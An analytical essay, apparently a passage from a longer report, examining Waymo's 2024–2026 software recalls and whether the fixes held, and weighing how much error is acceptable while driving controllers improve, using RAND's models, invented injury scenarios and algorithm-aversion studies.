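Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, every Waymo then able to drive on freeways without a driver. Between 16 and 29 June, the cars received an update that improved their recognition of construction zones, ranked those zones above other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of closures known in advance and gave remote agents more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.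 This remedy was more thorough than the school-bus one because it included a measure for when recognition fails.

Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the next recall filing, which lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (The Straits Times) dates the two incidents that prompted the ban to 5 and 6 November. In the second, the car briefly used the shoulder to try to get past the police. Waymo's cars were still on the freeways three days later, when the last three closed-lane incidents occurred.

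The ban took effect on 11 November. On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. The company was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Until the remedy is ready, the cars stay off freeways in every state.

Waymo and California's regulator appear to disagree about whether the cars entered closed lanes in the autumn for the same reason as in the spring. Waymo filed a new recall instead of reopening the old one and attributed the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances, which suggests that it sees a different fault. The regulator treated them as a recurrence of the same problem. The June update did not work if the cause is the same, but it may have fixed the original fault if the cause is new.

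We can't tell from the counts which of these is right. Eleven incidents in 40 days is close to the spring's 13 in 38, but the rate per closure may still have fallen, because Waymo had more cars by then and a larger service area. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo expanded in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August. If its cars were passing three times as many closures in October as in April, the rate per closure had fallen by about 70 percent. It would be useful to know how often the cars entered a closed lane when they came to one, and Waymo could work that out by comparing its routes with the road agencies' records of closures.

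All 13 spring entries fell on just three days. The cars all run much the same software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next, whereas human drivers tend to make different mistakes from one another. The 13 entries may therefore amount to only a handful of independent failures. If the cars on each of those days entered the same closure, Waymo could have prevented 10 of the entries by diverting the rest of the fleet as soon as the first car went in.

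### Floods, hand signals and gates

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. That same day, as an interim measure, Waymo changed its maps and kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall in May, and the agency told the company to file a description of it.

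It was probably not the first such case. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April. More cases seem to have followed. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Floods are harder to exclude than freeways because someone has to predict which streets will flood, and the prediction can be wrong.

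The recall for police hand signals, 26E087, stems from a collision on 8 May 2026. The fullest description is in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the filing by the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies. An officer directing traffic signalled the car to stop, and it stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo updated the fleet between mid-September and 6 November. As with the school buses, the car stopped correctly but was wrong to start again, so tests that end once the car has stopped would miss both faults.

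An older recall looks more successful. NHTSA had collected 16 reports, from December 2022 onwards, of Waymo cars hitting gates, chains and similar objects. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* (2025) reports that Waymo had updated the software on all its cars by 26 December 2024, more than four months before the recall became public. Waymo claimed only that the update made such collisions much less likely. None of the five later recalls concerns gates or chains.

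| Fault, recall and vehicles | First known incident | Interim measure | Remedy | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains, 25E034, 1,212 | December 2022 | None reported | Software, November to December 2024 | None among the later recalls |
| Passing stopped school buses, 25E084, 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None reported; Waymo declined Austin's request for a pause | Software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | Yes, from December 2025 at the latest; no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
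| Entering flooded roads, 26E026, 3,791 | 4 April 2026 (20 April in the filing) | Limits by weather and place from 20 April | Still in development in May 2026 | Yes, it seems, in May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones, 26E035, 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | Freeway restrictions in April and again from 19 May | Software and operating changes, 16 to 29 June 2026 | Yes, in autumn 2026, from the same or a similar fault |
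| Entering closed freeway lanes, 26E086, 4,488 | October 2026 | No driverless freeway trips | Still in development in late November 2026 | Cannot recur while the cars stay off freeways |
| Moving off against a police hand signal, 26E087, 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | None reported | Software, mid-September to 6 November 2026 | None reported by the end of November 2026 |

Of the three driving-software remedies from 2024 onwards that have been in service for at least four months, two did not end the failures. The third, for collisions with gates, apparently did. Gates are solid and stationary, and hitting one damages the car and produces a crash report, so this fault is easier both to fix and to count. The hand-signal remedy is too recent to judge, especially since the cars probably meet few officers directing traffic.

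### Fixes by other makers

The closest comparison to Waymo's recall remedies is Tesla's update to Autopilot after its December 2023 recall, which was also a wireless change to driving software and which NHTSA also re-examined. But Tesla tried to correct its drivers' behaviour through warnings, while Waymo was correcting how the car drives itself. A driver can ignore a better warning, so a crash after Tesla's update does not by itself show that the software failed to work as designed. NHTSA's test with a covered camera, in which it found no difference in the warnings, was better evidence because it did not depend on drivers' behaviour or exposure data.

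Fixes also fail in much simpler software that needs none of the judgement driving does. In September 2024 Ford recalled some Maverick pickups because the reversing camera's picture could freeze, and its dealers updated the software. NHTSA later received five complaints about frozen pictures in vehicles that already had the update, along with further reports from Ford, and opened a query in October 2026. Waymo's recurring faults are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of something peculiar to learned controllers.

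Hardware recalls, by contrast, often go wrong because the manufacturer can't tell which vehicles have the defect. Another query from October 2026 concerns loose parts in battery packs for trucks and buses. Volvo Trucks had first recalled 13 vehicles, and after three expansions the total was 174. Waymo doesn't have this problem because it owns its cars, knows what software each one runs, and can change them all within two weeks. But because its cars are uniform, an incomplete remedy leaves part of the problem in all of them.

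### Low crash rates and recurring faults

Despite these recalls, Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers. In December 2025 it claimed 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries in the cities where it operates, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Its figure for serious injuries was 92 percent in June 2026, and by the autumn it claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

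Percentages like these come from comparing two rates:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{Waymo's crashes per million miles}}{\text{human drivers' crashes per million miles}}$$

The first rate is fairly easy to check, because companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA. The second is an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads. It depends on how many crashes people fail to report and on whether the human and automated miles were driven on similar roads, since city streets and freeways produce different numbers and kinds of crashes.

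As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over Waymo's miles and its cars had 8, a reduction of 92 percent. Chance alone could move the reduction to anywhere between about 84 and 97 percent. If the human estimate were twice too high, the reduction would still be 84 percent, and the estimate would have to be more than 12 times too high to eliminate the reduction. An error in the human estimate could easily change the size of the reduction, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

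NPR mentions outside analyses, by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that also support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025, as the company put more cars on the road. If the crash rate in Los Angeles fell too, the cars must have driven more than three times as far there as in 2024.

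There is much less evidence on deaths. By September 2026, Waymo had still reported slightly fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's rule requires even for cars with no deaths.

The crash rate is also a poor measure of safety around school buses, because passing a stopped bus becomes a crash only if a child is in the way and the car fails to brake. Waymo pointed out in its recall form that the sensors for detecting people kept working while the cars drove past, which makes a collision less likely than with a distracted human driver. But a child can still step out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop. In January 2026 a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate investigation. It had not led to a recall by the end of November.

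Such a fault can be nearly invisible in a fleet's average crash rate. As a rough example, suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 100 crashes with injuries. It also illegally passes 60 stopped school buses a year, and 1 pass in 1,000 injures a child. The school-bus fault then adds 0.06 injury crashes a year to the 100. If a bad update made the fault ten times as common, it would add 0.6 instead, raising the crash rate by about half a percent, far less than the rate varies by chance from year to year. Parents in Austin would notice 600 violations a year long before they showed up in the crash statistics.

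## How much error is acceptable while a controller is being improved?

A fleet of driverless cars can injure fewer people than human drivers would and still pass stopped school buses for months while engineers work on a fix. The company will usually want to keep the cars in service meanwhile. It can argue that taking them off the road would also hurt people, because human drivers cause injuries too.

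### The case for early use

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy that lets consumers use automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, present a model that calculates the road deaths in each year with and without automated cars. They stress that it does not forecast how fast automated cars will spread or improve, so the user enters assumptions about both. The user also enters how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, whether automated cars will lead people to travel more, and whether cars already sold can receive upgrades.

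The researchers ran it with 500 sets of assumptions. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every case, and in the near term in most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives the difference as thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. RAND illustrates the result with two scenarios for the United States:

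| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% better than human drivers | By 2035 | From the start |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, but the comparison would work the same way with later dates.

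In these two scenarios, early introduction seems to save more lives mainly because people switch to automated cars 20 years earlier. RAND emphasises that the cars learn from driving, so wide use makes them safer sooner, but this faster learning seems to matter much less. Suppose that the cars' share of travel grows linearly to 80 percent and that annual deaths without them stay constant. Early introduction then saves about 1.9 times as many lives as late introduction, which matches RAND's totals. If the early cars took until 2040 to become 90 percent safer, they would save only about 2 percent fewer lives.

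Early introduction saves more lives than late introduction only if the early cars eventually improve. If they stayed 10 percent safer than human drivers forever, they would save about 125,000 lives by 2070 by the same rough calculation, far fewer than late introduction would.

Kalra thought the right safety threshold for selling self-driving cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. RAND discloses that her spouse co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

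### Five years of invented harm

The cars in RAND's model are safer than human drivers from their first day. Early deployment is harder to justify for a controller that starts out worse. Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year. A new controller would injure 120 in its first year, and corrections would reduce that number by 20 every year. The city can allow the controller at once, or wait two years while engineers improve it off the public roads.

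| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Use at once, corrections work | 120 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 400 |
| Use at once, corrections fail | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 600 |
| Wait two years, equally fast improvement off the road | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 380 |
| Wait two years, no improvement off the road | 100 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 500 |

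Early use prevents 100 injuries if the corrections work and causes 100 if they fail. If the city has to commit for all five years, it should therefore choose early use only if the corrections are more likely to work than to fail.

The city can accept a lower chance of success if it is able to withdraw the controller. Ending the trial after two years without improvement would limit the total to 540 injuries, and early use would then be worth trying if the chance of success were above about 29 percent. But the city may not be able to tell after two years whether the controller is improving. A fall from 120 injuries to 100 is only slightly larger than the difference of about 15 that chance typically produces between two such years. A fall from 120 to 80 by the third year would be much clearer, but waiting until then raises the required chance of success to about 38 percent.

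Whether waiting is better than early use depends on how fast the controller improves off the road. If it does so at a fraction f of its speed in public use, the total after a two-year wait is

$$500 - 120f$$

This equals the 400 injuries that occur if early use succeeds when f is about 0.83. The city should therefore wait if simulation and private testing are at least 83 percent as good as public use. If they are worse than that and the corrections are likely to work, it should start at once.

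The answer changes if the controller is already slightly better than human drivers. If it starts at 90 injuries a year instead of 120, early use leads to 250 injuries over the five years, while a two-year wait leads to 290 even if the controller improves just as fast off the road. Even if every correction fails, early use leads to 450 injuries, compared with 500 for human drivers. The long-term advantage of early use held up under all of Kalra and Groves' assumptions because their cars were better than the drivers they replaced from the start. A company that relies on their argument first has to show that its controller is better than human drivers, and RAND's earlier work explains how hard that is.

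Corrections can also succeed in part. Waymo's overall crash rate appears to be falling even though some of its faults returned after a fix.

Companies also often learn from public use because the alternatives are more expensive or less informative. A fleet has to drive a long way to encounter rare situations, but it can do so with a person at the wheel or with the new software in shadow mode. Using drivers means paying them, while shadow mode gives up some of what the company would learn by letting the new version act. Supervised testing also carries risks, as the death in Tempe showed.

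### Who bears the risk

A total can fall while some people become less safe. In this second invented city, a controller cuts the number of injuries by 40 percent:

| People injured per year | Human drivers | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 35 |
| Adults on foot or on bicycles | 15 | 15 |
| Children at bus stops | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The people in cars receive the whole benefit, while the risk doubles for children crossing in front of school buses. Passengers can also decide whether to get in, and they get a ride in return for their risk, but the children have no such choice and gain nothing from the trip.

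A lack of individual consent from bystanders cannot by itself rule out driverless cars, because it would also rule out ordinary cars, whose drivers are sometimes drunk or distracted. Communities usually manage such risks through public bodies that can set conditions. Waymo's refusal to pause operations during school-bus hours in Austin is a stronger ground for complaint than the lack of consent from every pedestrian, because somebody responsible for the children had asked for that specific protection.

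Granting the request would have led to other injuries. If the controller in the table stopped driving for a third of the day, and injuries were spread evenly over the day, about 15 more people in cars would be injured each year. That is more than the five additional injuries to children that the pause is meant to prevent. A narrower measure, such as keeping the cars away from streets where a school bus is stopping, could protect the children while adding far fewer injuries.

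The real figures for adult pedestrians look better than those in this example. If Waymo's claim of far fewer pedestrian injuries is right, most people outside its cars benefit as well. The objection would then apply to smaller groups, such as children boarding school buses, whose injuries are too few to affect the average.

### When the company knows about the fault

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, focuses on faults that a company already knows about. He asks what should make a company take its cars off the road once there is documented proof that they break a traffic law, and whether outsiders should help decide. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid school buses, and that as far as is publicly known it did neither.

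Koopman argues that a human driver who had passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. He thinks regulators should act before a robotaxi kills a child, and proposes a system like the points system for human drivers. Repeated dangerous driving would force a company to stop operating or to exclude the situation where it occurs from its operating domain.

Waymo's fleet drives 2 million miles a week, about as far as 8,000 typical Americans, so comparing it with a single driver needs some care. A few dozen violations among 8,000 people would not be remarkable. Giving the whole fleet one licence and counting its violations would therefore punish companies for being large. A fairer measure would be violations per stopped bus that the fleet encounters.

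Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo has claimed that its cars performed better than human drivers after the first update. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

But the analogy with a licence also captures whether drivers share the same faults and whether they improve after a penalty, which a rate leaves out. Eight thousand people make their mistakes separately, and most respond to a fine. Koopman cites a reoffending figure of only 2 percent for drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras. Waymo's cars share their software, and the fleet kept committing the same violation after the company had received citations and released a fix.

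A commenter on Koopman's post defended judging cars by their average safety. The commenter wrote that almost everybody who reads the post commits ten or more moving violations a day, and that cars that are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations may be acceptable if many fewer people die.

Koopman and his reader are largely answering different questions. The average crash rate is useful for deciding whether a city should have driverless cars at all. Once a company knows that its cars drive past school buses, it can choose between human drivers, the faulty fleet, and the same fleet with a restriction around school buses. If the restriction has few drawbacks, a low average crash rate doesn't justify leaving it out.

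A known fault is morally different from an unforeseen one, even though a child who is hit suffers the same injury, because a company can't restrict a car in a situation that nobody has recognised as dangerous. Waymo may have had no reasonable way to prevent the first car from passing a bus. By the tenth incident, it could have reduced the danger, so keeping the cars in service without a restriction was a decision to leave the children exposed.

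Koopman also questions whether companies can rely on their safety records. Either Waymo had missed or ignored the school-bus fault for years, or the fault was new and the millions of earlier safe miles, driven with different software, did not predict how the new version would behave around buses. Waymo's recall report suggests the fault was new, since it describes one that arrived with a new release.

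### What people accept

Psychologists have studied how people respond to a machine's errors mostly by asking them to bet on predictions. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such studies. In the first, 361 people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model also predicted the students' performance. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. Others saw the results of their own predictions, of both, or of neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

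People who had seen the model at work chose it less often, even though it was more accurate. Human errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in this task and 90 to 97 percent larger in a second task, in which participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Across the studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but as a group they were among the least likely to bet on it.

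The researchers call this algorithm aversion and attribute it to people losing more confidence in the model after seeing its errors than in themselves after seeing their own. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, average confidence in the model was 3.75 on a five-point scale among those who had seen no results and 3.34 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors lowered people's confidence in themselves from 2.92 to 2.78, a difference that could be due to chance.

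People don't reject algorithms in general. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) points out that most participants in earlier research chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. It tests whether giving people some control makes an imperfect model more acceptable to them. In one experiment, 288 people predicted high-school students' results on a mathematics test, knowing that the model was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

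| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Overrule 10 of its 20 predictions | 73% |

Dietvorst and colleagues report that people who could adjust every prediction changed them by less than 5 percentiles on average. They also found that people who could make changes predicted more accurately than those who could not, mainly because more of them relied on the model. A further study found that people wanted some control, but the amount hardly mattered.

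This may help a company persuade its customers, but it is not much evidence of safety. A stop button might make a passenger more willing to accept a robotaxi, whether or not the button would prevent a crash, and it gives pedestrians no control over the car.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, suspected that people distrust algorithms after errors because they assume that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. In one of their seven studies, 400 people rated their trust in either a psychologist or an algorithm that evaluated personality traits. Half of them read only that 80 percent of the evaluations had been correct. The others read that accuracy had been 60 percent for the first three months, 70 percent for the first six months and 80 percent for the first year.

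On a seven-point scale, average trust in the algorithm was 4.48 without the history and 5.00 with it, while trust in the psychologist barely differed (4.96 and 4.97). Participants seem to have assumed that a person would learn, but wanted evidence that an algorithm had learned.

The additional trust may have been partly justified. If the algorithm made the same number of evaluations each month, an average accuracy of 70 percent after six months and 80 percent after a year means that it was right 90 percent of the time in the second half of the year. Participants who saw only the 80 percent figure had no reason to expect that. However, the same history did not increase trust in the psychologist, so better recent performance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

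Later experiments merely described the algorithm as one that learns. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 people, who could earn money by making good choices in financial or healthcare tasks. Participants relied more on algorithms labelled as "learning" than on algorithms without the label. However, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two experiments in which the strength of people's aversion to algorithms varied.

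All of these experiments used predictions or advice, and a wrong prediction of a student's grades cannot injure anyone. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 1,745 Americans about self-driving cars. Only 11 percent said they would ride in one that was 10 percent safer than the average driver, the level at which Kalra and Groves' early policy allows these cars. The typical respondent also believed that 66 percent of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove the way he or she did.

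In a later experiment with 1,925 people, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than 68 percent. The researchers told half of the participants that most people overestimate their own driving. Being told this lowered their ratings of their own driving by about 12 percentiles and made them demand less safety from human drivers, but it did not detectably change what they demanded from self-driving cars.

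These answers are about hypothetical cars, as Shariff and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran that experiment in May 2018, two months after the Tempe crash, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car. People who can now book a ride may judge by their own trips, and some may come to trust the cars too much.

### Reasons for a stricter standard

A survey can show that people would refuse a car, but not whether they should. If they refuse it only because a machine's mistake upsets them more than a worse mistake by a person, they may end up with more injuries. Shariff and colleagues describe an older experiment with the same pattern. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. If both outcomes were equally bad, they accepted almost twice the total risk to avoid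 being harmed by something meant to protect them.

One stronger reason for demanding more of a machine is that the average driver is a poor comparison for somebody who drives sober and rested. Suppose that drunk or exhausted people drive 10 percent of all miles and cause half of all injuries. The remaining drivers then have an injury rate 44 percent below the average. A car that is 10 percent safer than average would be about 1.6 times as dangerous as they are, so they would be right to refuse it even if nobody overestimated their own skill. The same car would still be much safer than a drunk or exhausted driver.

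Uncertainty is another good reason to require a larger margin, which gives some protection against an estimate that is too favourable. A claim that a car is 10 percent safer may be wrong, because it takes billions of miles to establish such a small difference in deaths. A faulty update can also affect every car in a fleet within days, so the harm from one mistake can grow much faster than it would among human drivers.

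Public reactions also affect the calculation. If a crash at the end of the second year in the first invented city led voters to ban the controller, the total would be 120 + 100 + 300 = 520 injuries, more than with human drivers alone. A regulator may therefore have a practical reason to set a stricter safety standard than the injury totals alone would justify. But a company could also use the label "learning" to win public support while its fixes keep failing, and the public would then accept more error than it should.

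### Parcels, servers and pedestrians

The five-year calculation treats all harms alike, but some can be undone and some cannot.

| Failure | Can anyone undo the harm? | Who bears it? | Can the controller improve without putting outsiders at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dropped parcel | Usually, with a refund or a replacement | The company, and a customer who has to wait | Yes, by practising on spare boxes |
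| An overheated server room | Often, if operators take over in time, though data may be lost | The data centre and its customers | Largely, by recommending settings that people check first |
| An injured pedestrian | Often not | Somebody who may have gained nothing from the trip | Partly, in simulation and on closed courses |

Adding up the costs is a reasonable way to decide how many dropped parcels to accept. If the arms in the invented warehouse drop 120 boxes a day at first and people would drop 100, the company can accept the additional 20 while the controller improves, because it pays for nearly all of them itself and can stop the experiment without leaving anyone permanently worse off.

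In a server room, the acceptable error depends on which limit the controller breaks. A setting that wastes some electricity costs the operator money, and engineers can correct it later. Overheating can damage equipment and interrupt services for customers who had no part in the decision. The operator can let the controller waste some electricity while a separate system enforces the temperature limit, much as in Google's data centres.

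Improving a controller after it hits a pedestrian can prevent injuries to other people, but it cannot compensate the person who was hit. Preventing those injuries is a good reason to improve the controller, but a weak justification for starting with one that is known to be worse than human drivers, especially if engineers could improve it elsewhere first. It would be fairer to require that the controller start out safer than human drivers, that no recognisable group face a higher risk than before, and that the company keep it away from situations in which it has a known dangerous fault until tests support the correction.

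The right standard depends on the consequences of an error as well as the industry. A parcel may contain medicine that a patient needs that day, and a server room may hold records that a hospital needs in an emergency. A warehouse can let its robot arms practise on shampoo while people pack the medicine.
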